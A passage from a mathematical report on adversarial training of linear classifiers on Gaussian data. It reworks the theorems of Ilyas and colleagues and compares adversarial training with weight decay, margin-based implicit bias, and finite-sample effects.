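Theorem 1 of the paper measures how much an adversary can raise the loss of the standard model. Here the adversary has no fixed budget but pays a price C for the squared length of each perturbation. (The theorem as printed charges for the length itself, but the derivation needs the square.) The best attack moves each input further from its class mean. Along a principal axis with variance σ², it multiplies the deviation from the mean by Cσ²/(Cσ² − 1), provided that C exceeds one divided by the smallest variance. If we leave out the factor ½, the loss rises by the sum over all axes of

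( Cσₖ² / (Cσₖ² − 1) )² − 1.

Each term is a convex function of the variance, so for a fixed total variance the sum is smallest when all variances are equal. In the running example, with Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and C = 200, the loss rises by 3.01. If both features had variance 0.505, with the same total, the loss would rise by only 0.04.

Ilyas and colleagues describe this as a misalignment between how the adversary and the model measure distance, the same mismatch that Bhagoji and colleagues identified. The class mean does not appear in Theorem 1, so the theorem assigns equal vulnerability to the mean vectors (2.83, 0) and (0, 0.283) from the previous section, although the lowest possible robust error is far higher for the second. The theorem measures damage to the fit of the distribution, not misclassification.

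### The learned covariance

For Theorem 2, Ilyas and colleagues change the problem slightly. The adversary chooses one matrix M for the whole data set, diagonal in the principal axes of Σ, and moves every input by M times its deviation from the learned class mean. The squared length of the perturbation must average ε² over the data, so some inputs can move further than ε and others less.

Along one principal axis, let σ be the true standard deviation, τ the learned one and M the matching entry of the matrix. The attack multiplies deviations along this axis by 1 + M. The adversary wants to make the average of (1 + M)²σ²/τ², summed over the axes, as large as the budget allows. With a Lagrange multiplier m for the budget, the condition for a maximum is

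(1 + M)/τ² = mM, and so M = 1/(mτ² − 1).

Ilyas and colleagues write λ for this multiplier. It is large when the budget is small, because each extra unit of budget then does a lot of damage. As the budget grows, so does 1/m.

The learner's side of the problem relies on Danskin's theorem, a result about minimising a worst case. It allows one to differentiate the worst-case loss while holding the worst attack fixed, and Ilyas and colleagues show that its conditions hold if the learner's parameters are Σ_r⁻¹ and Σ_r⁻¹μ_r. For a fixed M the best mean is the true one, μ_r = μ, since the attack stretches the data evenly on both sides of the mean. The best variance is simply the variance of the attacked data:

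τ² = (1 + M)²σ².

Taking square roots and inserting the adversary's M gives τ = mτ²σ/(mτ² − 1), which rearranges to the quadratic equation

τ² − στ − 1/m = 0.

Its positive solution is the learned standard deviation,

τ = σ/2 + √(σ²/4 + 1/m).

Squaring this on every axis and collecting the results in a matrix gives the formula in Theorem 2:

Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/m + √(Σ/m + Σ²/4).

The formula looks less like the ridge form Σ + λI than it is. By the quadratic equation, the learned variance exceeds the true one by

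τ² − σ² = (1/m)(1 + σ/τ).

Since σ/τ lies between 0 and 1, the robust fit adds between 1/m and 2/m to every variance. It adds close to 1/m on axes with little variance and close to 2/m on axes with a lot, but the small variances still grow by far the most in relative terms. In the running example with 1/m = 0.1, the variance of the first feature rises from 1 to 1.19, and that of the second from 0.01 to 0.137. The learned standard deviations are therefore 1.09 and 0.37 instead of 1 and 0.1.

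Ilyas and colleagues interpret the result as a prior, an assumption built into training independently of the data. Adversarial training fits the classifier as though the data varied more evenly in all directions than they do, and a larger perturbation budget ε strengthens this assumption. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional experiment in which, as ε grew, the learned mean did not change but the learned covariance blended with the identity matrix.

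### The largest angle that a covariance allows

By Theorem 3, the smallest value of cos θ over all mean vectors is strictly larger for the robust classifier than for the standard one, so the largest possible angle is smaller.

The proof needs to know how far a matrix can turn a vector. Let A be a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between a and b, with a > 0. Then (A − aI)(bI − A) has no negative eigenvalues, and for any vector x this means

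‖Ax‖² + ab‖x‖² ≤ (a + b) xᵀAx.

The left-hand side is at least 2√(ab) ‖Ax‖‖x‖, because the sum of two squares is never less than twice the product of their roots. Dividing by (a + b)‖Ax‖‖x‖ gives

xᵀAx / (‖Ax‖‖x‖) ≥ 2√(ab)/(a + b) = 2√κ/(1 + κ),

where κ = b/a. This is the bound that the first section took from Kantorovich. *A Note on Kantorovich and Ando Inequalities* (2019) has it in squared form, for a more general class of operators. *A new L^p-Antieigenvalue Condition for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Operators* (2015) describes the right-hand side as the geometric mean of the extreme eigenvalues divided by their arithmetic mean.

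Some vector always reaches the bound. *Antieigenvalue Analysis, New Applications* (Gustafson, 2015) gives a formula for the vectors that a positive definite matrix turns the most, called antieigenvectors. Applied to the weights Σ⁻¹μ, the formula places the worst mean in the plane of the axes with the largest and smallest variance, with components proportional to the standard deviations along those axes. Both components are then the same number of standard deviations from zero, so the two features are equally good evidence but differ as much as possible in scale. The mean in the running example has this form, so its angle reaches the limit for κ = 100.

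What remains is to show that the learned covariance has a smaller condition number than the true one. Ilyas and colleagues do this by splitting Σ_r into two parts and bounding the condition number of each. The formula for the standard deviations is quicker. Dividing it by σ gives

τ/σ = ½ + √(¼ + 1/(mσ²)),

which is larger for small σ than for large σ. The adversary therefore stretches the smallest standard deviation by a larger factor than the largest one, the ratio between them shrinks, and κ, the square of that ratio, shrinks too. Since 2√κ/(1 + κ) rises as κ falls towards 1, the largest angle falls.

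The strict inequality holds for every covariance Σ except multiples of the identity, an exception the theorem omits. For those, κ is 1 before and after training, so both minima equal 1. The theorem's wording, that the largest angle "can be smaller" for the robust model, is weaker than its formula.

In the running example with 1/m = 0.1, κ falls from 100 to about 8.7 and the largest angle from 78.6° to 52.5°.

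### From the worst mean to every mean

These two angles come from different data sets. The standard classifier's angle is largest when the mean is (2, 0.2). For that mean, robust training changes the weights to (1.68, 1.46) and reduces the angle from 78.6° to 35.3°. The robust classifier's angle is largest when the mean's components are in the ratio of the learned standard deviations, about 2.95 to 1. Scaled to the same length as (2, 0.2), this mean is (1.90, 0.65), and it gives an angle of 69.6° for the standard classifier and 52.5° for the robust one.

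Theorem 3 doesn't establish whether the angle falls for a particular data set's mean vector, and a smaller condition number alone wouldn't guarantee that it does. Suppose that some procedure changed the variances of three features from 100, 1 and 1 to 10, 1 and 2. The condition number would fall from 100 to 10. But for the mean (0, 1, 1), the angle would rise from zero to 18.4°, because the procedure would have made the second and third variances unequal.

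The formulas for τ and τ/σ show that the robust fit keeps the variances in order and stretches small ones by larger factors, so the lemma in the previous section applies. For every mean μ, robust training therefore never increases the angle between the gradient and the line between the class means, and it strictly reduces the angle unless μ lies in a single eigenspace of Σ.

The same holds between any two budgets. As 1/m rises, log τ rises at the rate

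1 / ( 2R(σ/2 + R) ), with R = √(σ²/4 + 1/m).

This rate is lower for larger σ, so increasing the budget further again stretches small standard deviations by a larger factor than large ones. In Ilyas and colleagues' model, the alignment angle therefore falls steadily as the budget grows, whatever the mean. This result is considerably stronger than Theorem 3.

The table shows the running example at five values of 1/m. The budget is the root-mean-square length of the perturbation. For comparison, the last column gives the angle of the previous section's classifier with the lowest robust error, when ε is a fixed limit equal to the budget.

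| 1/m | Average budget ε | κ of learned covariance | Largest angle for any mean | Angle for μ = (2, 0.2) | Angle at lowest robust error, same ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 78.6° | 78.6° | 78.6° |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 39.0 | 71.8° | 69.9° | 76.1° |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 8.7 | 52.5° | 35.3° | 34.7° |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2.4 | 24.0° | 7.6° | 4.4° |
| 10 | 4.12 | 1.3 | 8.1° | 1.9° | none, as ε exceeds ‖μ‖ |

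### An attack on the fit

The adversaries behind the last two columns do different things, even though the columns are close enough to suggest one mechanism. To cause misclassifications, an adversary moves every input towards the boundary. Ilyas and colleagues' adversary instead makes inputs look improbable for their own class by pushing them further from the class mean, on whichever side of it they already lie.

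The input (3, 0.3) from class +1 lies further from the boundary than its class mean, (2, 0.2). At 1/m = 0.1, the likelihood attack moves it by (0.09, 0.27), to (3.09, 0.57). The input now fits its class much worse, because its second feature has gone from one to 3.7 true standard deviations above the mean. But it is also further from the boundary, so it is easier to classify correctly. By symmetry, the attack makes half of all inputs easier to classify. It widens the spread around the class means without moving them, whereas the attack that maximises errors shifts the means and doesn't change the spread.

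For the same reason, the likelihood attack causes fewer errors than an adversary who can move every input towards the boundary by the same ε. At 1/m = 0.1, where ε is 0.285, the robust weights misclassify 2.8% of inputs under the likelihood attack and 3.7% under the fixed-ε adversary.

Both attacks turn the weights because they make low-variance axes less reliable relative to their original precision. At ε = 0.285 the two attacks happen to lead to almost the same direction, and the robust error of the likelihood weights matches the lowest possible error to two digits. The likelihood weights have turned 6° further than the optimal weights at ε = 0.06, and 3° less at ε = 1.13.

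A larger difference is that the learned covariance depends on Σ and the budget but not on μ, so the likelihood model gives the same direction however close together the classes are. If both class means are divided by ten, an average budget of 0.285 still gives weights at 35.3° to μ, even though ‖μ‖ is then only 0.20 and an adversary with a fixed budget of 0.285 can merge the classes completely. The bottom row of the table shows that the likelihood model's weights keep turning as the budget grows well past the point where the adversary can merge the classes. Theorem 3 is sound as a statement about a robustly fitted distribution, but concluding that a robust *classifier* turns towards the class means also requires the result on robust error from the previous section.

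### An average budget instead of a fixed one

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to study an adversary who can move each input by at most ε, but they solved a simpler problem in which the budget applies on average, the attack is linear and ε is small. Two of these three simplifications don't change the result.

When the budget limits only the average squared length of the perturbations, no attack with the same budget does more damage than the linear attack. The adversary can treat m as a penalty per unit of squared length and choose the best perturbation for each input separately. That perturbation is always M times the deviation, with the same M for every input.

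The restriction to small ε comes from a lemma about the multiplier. When ε is large, several values of m satisfy the equations, and some give M negative entries. Ilyas and colleagues exclude these values only when ε is below a threshold that depends on Σ. But a negative entry is never the adversary's best choice. Making it positive keeps every perturbation the same length but pushes the inputs away from the mean instead of towards it, which raises the loss. The formula for Σ_r therefore holds for every ε.

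An earlier paper on a different problem confirms this. Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, wanted reliable estimates of Σ⁻¹ from few samples. They also fit a Gaussian by likelihood against an adversary, who may replace the fitted data distribution by any Gaussian within a given Wasserstein distance. That distance is the smallest root-mean-square movement that turns one distribution into the other, so it amounts to an average ℓ2 budget. For two covariance matrices with the same eigenvectors, its square is the sum over all axes of

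(τₖ − σₖ)²,

and this is also the link between ε² and m in Ilyas and colleagues' problem. Setting the derivative of Nguyen and colleagues' objective to zero gives the same quadratic equation for τ, with their multiplier γ in place of m. Their result covers every positive radius and requires no diagonal matrix. They also observed that the condition number of the estimate improves steadily towards 1 as the radius grows, which is the core of the proof of Theorem 3, although they had no interest in gradients.

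The average budget itself is a real change. With a single feature, a fixed budget lets the adversary move every input outwards by exactly ε, and the learned variance is

σ² + 2√(2/π) σε + ε²,

where 2√(2/π) is about 1.6. With an average budget it is (σ + ε)², so the middle term is 2σε. The adversary gains by spending more on inputs that are already far out. In the running example with 1/m = 0.1, about 4% of inputs move by more than twice ε.

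Ilyas and colleagues anticipate this objection with an argument about high dimension. The squared length of a perturbation is a sum over features, and a sum of many independent terms stays close to its average. They conclude that the two problems become identical as the number of dimensions grows to infinity. That is right if many axes share the perturbation about equally, but for small budgets each axis's share of the squared length is inversely proportional to its variance. If one axis has a variance of 10⁻⁶ and a thousand others have a variance of 1, the single axis receives 99.9% of the squared length, and the perturbation's length varies almost as much from input to input as it would in one dimension. The standard classifier can also have a large angle on data with a few directions of very low variance, so the argument is weakest where the theorem matters most, and the likelihood problem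 with a fixed budget remains unsolved there.

The appendix also uses ε inconsistently. The problem definition sets the average squared length to ε², but the calculation that links m to the budget sets it to ε, as do the bounds on m in Theorem 2. Under those bounds, 1/m appears to grow like √ε for small budgets. If ε is a length, as it is everywhere else in the paper, 1/m grows in proportion to ε. The inconsistency affects how quickly the angle falls as the budget increases, but not the formula for Σ_r or the angle at a given m.

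### Linear non-robust features

In their general framework, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Its usefulness is the average of y f(x), its correlation with the label y. A useful feature is robust if this correlation stays positive when an adversary perturbs every input in the worst way. In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper. In one of them, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) tested this definition on linear features.

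For a linear feature with direction a, he showed that an ℓ2 adversary reduces the correlation by exactly

ε‖a‖ / √(aᵀSa),

where S is the average of xxᵀ over all inputs. In the Gaussian model, the correlation that remains under attack works out as

(‖μ‖ cos θ − ε) ‖a‖ / √(aᵀSa),

with θ the angle between a and μ. A linear feature is therefore useful if its angle to μ is below 90°, and robust if ‖μ‖ cos θ, the distance from the class mean to the boundary, exceeds ε. At ε = 0.257 in the running example, the first feature is robust on its own and the second is useful but not robust.

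Goh looked for useful but non-robust features in the trucks and frogs of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. He tested the singular vectors of the data, which are the directions along which the images vary independently. The fine-grained, high-frequency directions were both less useful and less robust to an ℓ2 adversary than the coarse ones, and none stood out as useful but non-robust. But he could build such features in two ways. One was to add up many non-robust directions, each with the sign of its correlation with the label, so that their weak correlations combine. The other was to mix a robust, useful direction with a non-robust, useless one. The mixture correlates with the label because of its useful part, and an adversary can reverse that correlation through its useless part. Goh called this contamination and regarded it as a flaw in the definition, since the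 non-robust part contains no information about the label.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the point about the definition but said that their experiments rule out contamination. In the experiment they relied on, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, fixed in advance for each original class, and then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, every new label looks wrong. A network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Engstrom and colleagues argued that if the alterations had changed only useless components, the new network would have learned to associate the remaining useful features with the wrong classes and would have failed on ordinary images.

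In the Gaussian model, Goh's objection applies more broadly than he claimed. The part of a direction perpendicular to μ has no correlation with the label, while the part along μ is robust for every budget below ‖μ‖. Every useful but non-robust linear feature is therefore a contaminated mixture of the two, including the second feature of the running example, even though that feature is good evidence. The definition depends only on correlations with the label, so it doesn't distinguish a perpendicular part that helps by cancelling noise from one that doesn't.

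The relabelling experiment can tell, and a short calculation, which neither side gives, shows how. Move every input of class y a distance η along the weight direction towards the other class, and label it −y. In the new data set, the class with label +1 has mean ηw/‖w‖ − μ and the covariance is still Σ, so a new learner arrives at the weights

Σ⁻¹( ηw/‖w‖ − μ ).

If w is the linear discriminant, these weights classify more than half of the original data correctly when η exceeds ‖μ‖ cos θ, which is 0.40 in the running example. With η = 1, half the length of μ, the new classifier classifies 93% of the original inputs correctly, even though all its training labels were wrong.

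Suppose instead that the noise is equal in all directions, Σ = I, while the mean keeps its length of 2.01 and the first classifier keeps its angle of 78.6°. The perpendicular part of the weights is now useless, and for η = 1 the second classifier is wrong on 96% of the original inputs. So at least for linear classifiers, the experiment distinguishes a tilt that exploits the covariance from one that is useless, as Engstrom and colleagues claimed. The overfitted support vector machines of Tanay and Griffin had the useless kind of tilt. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that they had meant to deny only that removing overfitting would be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, not that overfitting can also produce them.

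## Does adversarial training by gradient descent find this direction?

In practice, adversarial training minimises a loss such as the logistic loss on inputs that an adversary has perturbed, usually by gradient descent, rather than minimising robust error directly or fitting a Gaussian distribution. With unlimited Gaussian data, the solution is exactly the weights with the lowest robust error. But if a linear classifier can separate the training set, a small enough perturbation budget doesn't change the final direction of the weights, and it can even make them turn away from the line between the class means faster.

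### The loss after the worst attack

Most classification losses depend on the input only through y w·x, the score with its sign chosen so that positive means correct. Write the loss as ℓ(y w·x), where ℓ is a decreasing function. The worst ℓ2 perturbation, a step of length ε along or against w, lowers y w·x by ε‖w‖. With the label included, it is

δ = −εyw/‖w‖.

Adversarial training therefore amounts to minimising the average of

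ℓ(y w·x − ε‖w‖),

with no inner maximisation left. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, derive this form and show that it is convex whenever ℓ is, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They also apply Danskin's theorem, which Ilyas and colleagues used for their Gaussian fit. It implies that the usual procedure is gradient descent on this objective: find the worst perturbations for the current weights, hold them fixed for one gradient step, then find them again.

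### The solution for Gaussian data

Let u = yx. In the Gaussian model, u follows N(μ, Σ) for both classes, and training minimises E ℓ(w·u − ε‖w‖), where E is the average over u. At a non-zero minimum the gradient vanishes, so

E[ℓ′ u] = ε E[ℓ′] w/‖w‖,

with ℓ′ evaluated at the attacked score. Stein's identity, which follows from integration by parts, simplifies the left-hand side. For a Gaussian u and a smooth function g,

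E[g(w·u) u] = μ E[g(w·u)] + Σw E[g′(w·u)].

With ℓ′ in the place of g, the condition becomes

μ E ℓ′ + Σw E ℓ″ = ε E[ℓ′] w/‖w‖.

Since ℓ′ is negative, we can rearrange this as

(Σ + λI) w = (|E ℓ′| / E ℓ″) μ, with λ = ε|E ℓ′| / (‖w‖ E ℓ″).

The weights again point along (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ. The ridge term λ seems to depend on the loss, but it doesn't. The first equation gives ‖w‖ = (|E ℓ′|/E ℓ″) ‖(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ‖, and inserting this into the expression for λ leaves

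ε = λ‖(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ‖.

This is the same equation that links the budget to the ridge term of the classifier with the lowest robust error. So any smooth, convex, decreasing loss with a finite non-zero minimiser gives exactly that classifier's direction, and the choice of loss affects only the length of w.

For the logistic loss, we can also find the length of w. The attack turns the classes into Gaussians with means ±(μ − z), for which the correct log-odds are 2(μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹x, so training converges to w = 2(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ. In the running example, standard logistic training tends to (4, 40), and adversarial training with ε = 0.257 tends to (3.64, 3.64).

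A non-zero minimiser requires ε < ‖μ‖. With a larger budget, the average attacked score w·μ − ε‖w‖ is never positive, so by convexity no weights give a lower loss than w = 0. Adversarial training then leads to zero weights instead of weights that point closer to μ.

Linear regression has the same cut-off. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that the zero solution is optimal exactly when the budget reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the rows of X are the training inputs, y lists the targets and ‖y‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. With targets of +1 and −1, this ratio is the length of the average of yx, which estimates ‖μ‖. The direction is slightly different because squared error also penalises scores that are too high, so the adversary pushes some inputs away from the boundary. Repeating the Stein calculation gives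 the ridge form, but with the λ that corresponds to a somewhat larger budget, so the weights turn further than the robust optimum does.

### What does this add to weight decay?

Weight decay adds (ν/2)‖w‖² to the standard loss. The same calculation gives

(Σ + λI) w = (|E ℓ′| / E ℓ″) μ, with λ = ν / E ℓ″,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are now evaluated at the unattacked score. As ν rises from zero, λ runs continuously from zero to infinity, so weight decay can reach every direction that adversarial training can. In the running example with logistic loss, a coefficient of about 0.002 gives the same 45° weight vector as a budget of 0.257. This is the population version of the effect that Tanay and Griffin saw when they varied the penalty on support vector machines.

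For Gaussian data, then, weight decay can match any direction that adversarial training finds. The advantage of adversarial training is that its budget is in the units of the attack. Someone who wants to withstand perturbations of length 0.257 can train with ε = 0.257, whichever loss they use. The matching weight decay coefficient ν depends on the loss and the data, so they would have to find it by testing.

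Ribeiro and colleagues compared ridge regression with ℓ2 adversarial training for regression on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each. They plotted the coefficients as the ridge penalty or the adversarial budget varied, and the two methods produced very similar curves. The main difference was that adversarial training set all coefficients to zero at a finite budget, whereas ridge regression only shrinks them towards zero. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends this work to kernel regression, where a function takes the place of the weight vector. It includes a bound on the norm of the learned function, not on any angle.

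The two penalties also behave differently during training. The adversarial term contributes ε|E ℓ′| w/‖w‖ to the gradient, which is what weight decay with coefficient

ν = ε|E ℓ′| / ‖w‖

would contribute. This coefficient shrinks as the classifier improves, because |E ℓ′| is small when most attacked inputs have a comfortably positive score. If training can make the attacked loss vanish, the penalty vanishes with it.

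### A linear loss removes the effect

For the loss ℓ(s) = −s, the objective is −w·μ + ε‖w‖. When ε < ‖μ‖, it has no finite minimum, but among weights of any given length the best direction is μ, with or without an adversary. The formula gives the same direction, because ℓ″ = 0 makes the ridge term infinite. Standard training turns away from μ only because a curved loss gives less weight to inputs that the classifier already gets right, which makes the spread of the scores matter.

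Smooth losses are nearly linear when the weight vector is short, as in Tanay and Griffin's account of weight decay, so gradient descent from w = 0 takes its first step along the average of yx. Standard and adversarial training therefore both begin aligned with the class means. Standard training turns away later, often slowly. In the running example, the second weight has to grow from 0 to 40, and a gradient step of size 1 can raise it by at most 0.2, so it needs at least 200 steps. It actually needs many more because |E ℓ′| soon falls well below 1. Stopping standard training early also leaves the gradient closer to μ, so a comparison of standard and adversarial gradients depends on how long each classifier trained.

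In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, Hayes (2020) studied the linear loss under an ℓ∞ budget, which lets the adversary change every feature by up to ε. The classes have equal noise in all directions and positive means μⱼ. If ε is below μⱼ, the weight on feature j grows without limit. If ε is above μⱼ, the best weight is zero, but gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps jumping across zero. On average, a step lowers a positive weight in proportion to ε − μⱼ and raises a negative one in proportion to ε + μⱼ. These steps balance when the weight is positive for a share ½ + μⱼ/(2ε) of the time. That share is about 83% for ε = 1.5μⱼ, Hayes's worked example, and still 52.5% for ε = 20μⱼ.

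The classifier can therefore remain accurate under a budget that should have made learning impossible. With 100 features of mean 1 and variance 1, Hayes found perfect test accuracy after about ten passes through the data for budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4. At a budget of 10, accuracy was between 80% and 90% for the linear and cross-entropy losses, but it swung between 0% and 100% for the hinge loss, which is zero for scores above a threshold and linear below it. Hayes warns against generalising from the Gaussian model, and a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a budget of about half the pixel range did no better than guessing.

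High accuracy in this experiment is weak evidence that the weights align with μ. With 100 such features, ‖μ‖ is 10, and a classifier with weights at 60° to μ would still misclassify fewer than one input in a million.

### When the training data are separable

A training set is linearly separable if some linear classifier classifies every input correctly. The margin of such a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training input. Let γ be the largest margin that any weight vector achieves with no intercept. The direction of the weight vector that achieves it is the maximum-margin direction. A support vector machine without regularisation finds this direction.

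Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that standard logistic regression finds it too, although nothing in the loss mentions margins. On separable data the loss has no finite minimum, because lengthening w always reduces it further. As w grows, the inputs nearest the boundary dominate the gradient, and w becomes a combination of them. The theorem holds for every separable training set, every starting point, and every smooth decreasing loss whose slope dies away exponentially, provided that the step size is small enough for the loss's curvature and the scale of the data. After t steps the weights are

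w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The loss falls like 1/t. The direction converges much more slowly: the distance between the normalised weights and their limit falls like 1/log t, and 1 − cos of the angle between them like 1/log² t. The result is specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam can have a different limit.

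An adversary with ε < γ reduces every training input's distance to the boundary by ε. The direction with the largest margin before the attack therefore also has the largest margin after it, so standard and adversarial training converge to the same direction. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* for the exponential loss, inputs of length at most 1, weights that start at zero and a suitably small step size. They also assumed that the inputs nearest the maximum-margin boundary span the whole space.

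The adversary does change the speed of convergence. Li and colleagues show that the part of w perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction stays bounded, while the length of w grows at least roughly like log t/(γ − ε). For a fixed budget, the angle to the limit still shrinks only logarithmically, though a budget close to γ makes it smaller by a constant factor. They get a much faster rate by choosing the budget according to the planned number of steps T, so that γ − ε shrinks roughly like 1/√T. The distance between the normalised weights and their limit then falls like 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for standard training. The printed formula for the budget has log T where the lemma behind it requires a multiple of log² T, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Using the fast rate in practice would require knowing γ beforehand.

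The limiting direction may be far from the line between the class means, and then faster convergence reverses the effect described in this report, leaving the adversarial weights farther from that line than the standard weights. This happens in Li and colleagues' own demonstration, which has four training inputs: (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1) in class +1, and (−0.5, −1) and (−0.75, −1) in class −1. The maximum-margin direction is (0, 1), with γ = 1, and the vector joining the class means is (1.375, 2), which is 34.5° away. Li and colleagues ran 25,000 steps of standard training and of adversarial training with ε = 0.95, and the adversarial weights came closer to (0, 1). An approximate calculation from their update rules puts the final standard weights about 28° from the vector joining the class means, and the final adversarial weights about 33° from it.

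When the budget ε exceeds the margin γ, adversarial training turns the gradient as expected. Li and colleagues prove that the attacked loss then has a unique finite minimiser, which also minimises the standard loss plus a multiple of ‖w‖. They credit Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, who in 2009 linked robustness to regularisation for support vector machines and for the Lasso, a form of regression that favours zero coefficients. In that earlier work, the regularised problem always has a finite minimiser, whereas here the penalty has no lasting effect until ε exceeds γ. As ε increases from γ to the length of the average of yx, the minimiser shrinks to zero and its direction moves from the maximum-margin direction to that of the average, which is parallel to the class-separating vector when the classes are equal in size. In the four-point example, this happens between ε = 1 and ε = 1.21.

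Samples from the Gaussian model can be separable too. If we draw 100 training inputs from the running example, the standard weights (2, 20) alone classify all 100 correctly in about 79% of samples. But no linear classifier has a robust error below 3.4% at ε = 0.257, so any weights fixed in advance have at most a 3% chance of keeping all 100 inputs further than 0.257 from the boundary. A budget of 0.257 will usually exceed γ, and the ridge formula remains a reasonable guide, apart from sampling error. When there are more features than training inputs, γ can be much larger, and the same budget may not change the limiting direction.

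Regression with more features than inputs behaves similarly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, up to a threshold budget, adversarial training gives exactly the shortest weight vector that fits every target. They give a formula for this threshold. With 60 inputs, it rose as they added features.

### Before convergence

Since the logarithmic rates are so slow, the weights at the end of a realistic run may be far from their limit. Charles and colleagues therefore asked how long training takes to reach a margin of at least ε, for the logistic loss, inputs of length at most 1 and ε < γ. With n training inputs and a small enough step size η, adversarial gradient descent needs at most about

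( n / (η(γ − ε)² ln 2) )^q

steps for any q > 1, once this number exceeds a constant that depends on q.

Standard gradient descent can take exponentially long. Their example has a single training input, (1, 0), in class +1, and starting weights (0, h). Standard training never changes the second weight, because the input has no second component, and the first weight grows only like log t. By direct calculation, a margin of ε takes about

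exp( hε / √(1 − ε²) )

steps. (The theorem as printed gives the larger number exp(h/(1 − ε)), which overstates the wait, but the growth is still exponential as ε approaches 1.) Adversarial training is much faster because the term ε‖w‖ penalises the second weight and shrinks it directly. It thus removes a tilt that comes from the starting weights alone, in a direction where the data don't vary.

In experiments on artificial data and data on two iris species, adversarial training with gradient steps quickly reached a margin of ε and then slowed down. Standard training took much longer to reach the same margins.

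### Refitting the classifier between attacks

All of these guarantees depend on updating the attack after each small change to the weights. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) instead analyses a procedure in which the adversary finds the worst perturbations for the current classifier, the learner fits a new classifier to the perturbed data as well as possible, and the cycle repeats. They use an ℓ∞ budget, the hinge loss and weight decay, and they assume that the features are independent within each class.

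If a feature's mean is no larger than ε, the adversary can push it to the other side of zero. The refitted classifier then reverses the sign of that feature's weight, the adversary pushes the other way, and the weight can flip back and forth indefinitely. Balcan and colleagues prove that the procedure doesn't converge when there are enough such features and enough weight decay. Minimising the closed-form loss instead gives these features a weight of exactly zero. The same weights are the learner's move in the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves that neither player can improve on alone. The equilibrium adversary shifts the means of the vulnerable features to zero and no further, so the learner gains nothing by reversing signs.

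The failure occurs under ℓ2 as well as ℓ∞. In the running example, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.257, the learner's best reply to a shift z is the weight vector Σ⁻¹(μ − z). An adversary facing the standard weights (2, 20) uses almost the whole budget on the second feature, moving its mean from 0.2 to about −0.06. The learner replies with weights of roughly (2.0, −5.6). The next attack moves the mean from 0.2 to about 0.44, and the reply is (1.9, 44). The weights then alternate between about (2.0, −5.7) and (1.9, 44.3), at 76° and 82° to μ. Their robust errors are 27% and 39%, compared with 15.8% for the standard weights and 3.4% for the minimiser of the closed-form loss.

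Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish MNIST 0s from 1s, with an ℓ∞ budget of a quarter of the pixel range, and found that the number of gradient steps per attack matters. With one step, the alternating procedure did about as well as training on the closed-form loss, as one would expect from Danskin's theorem. Its robust accuracy was about 10% lower with two steps and almost 20% lower with three. With five steps, its robust accuracy was about 20% after ten rounds, compared with about 80% for the closed-form loss.

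Keeping earlier adversarial examples in the training set doesn't guarantee quick progress either. Charles and colleagues let the learner choose any classifier that separates the original data and all adversarial examples so far. Even with two original inputs, an unlucky sequence of choices can keep the margin small for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features.

A linear model can be trained without alternation by minimising the closed-form loss. The only difficulty is the term ε‖w‖, whose kink at w = 0 slows ordinary gradient methods in the worst case. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) make the objective smooth by replacing this term with an extra variable that must be at least as large. After each gradient step, their algorithm moves the weights and the extra variable to the nearest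 values that satisfy this constraint. After k steps, the gap to the minimum loss is guaranteed to be at most proportional to 1/k, or to 1/k² with momentum, compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on worst-case examples.

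## What changes when the classifier learns from a finite sample?

Even an algorithm that minimises the adversarial loss exactly does so on a training set, not on the distribution it was drawn from. In the running example, which has two features and 100 training inputs, the measured class-separating vector is typically only about 0.4° from the true one. With thousands of features the error can exceed 60°, and the ridge formula does not account for this error because it assumes unlimited data.

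### From the angle to robust accuracy

Estimation error is easiest to isolate when the noise is equal in all directions, Σ = σ²I. The ideal standard and robust classifiers then both point along μ, so any angle comes from the sample. For weights of length 1, w·μ is ‖μ‖ cos θ and the scores have standard deviation σ. The earlier formula for robust error then gives a robust accuracy, the share of inputs that stay correct under attack, of

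Φ( (‖μ‖ cos θ − ε)/σ ).

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) proves the same formula for general covariances and norms. In the equal-noise case, the classifier whose gradient makes the smaller angle with the line between the class means has the lower error at every perturbation budget, including zero, so standard and robust accuracy don't conflict. But the same angle increases the error far more when there is an adversary.

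The simplest way to estimate μ is to average yx over the n training inputs. This sample mean equals μ plus noise of variance σ²/n in each of d features, so its squared length is about ‖μ‖² + dσ²/n. The noise has almost no component along μ when d is large, which gives

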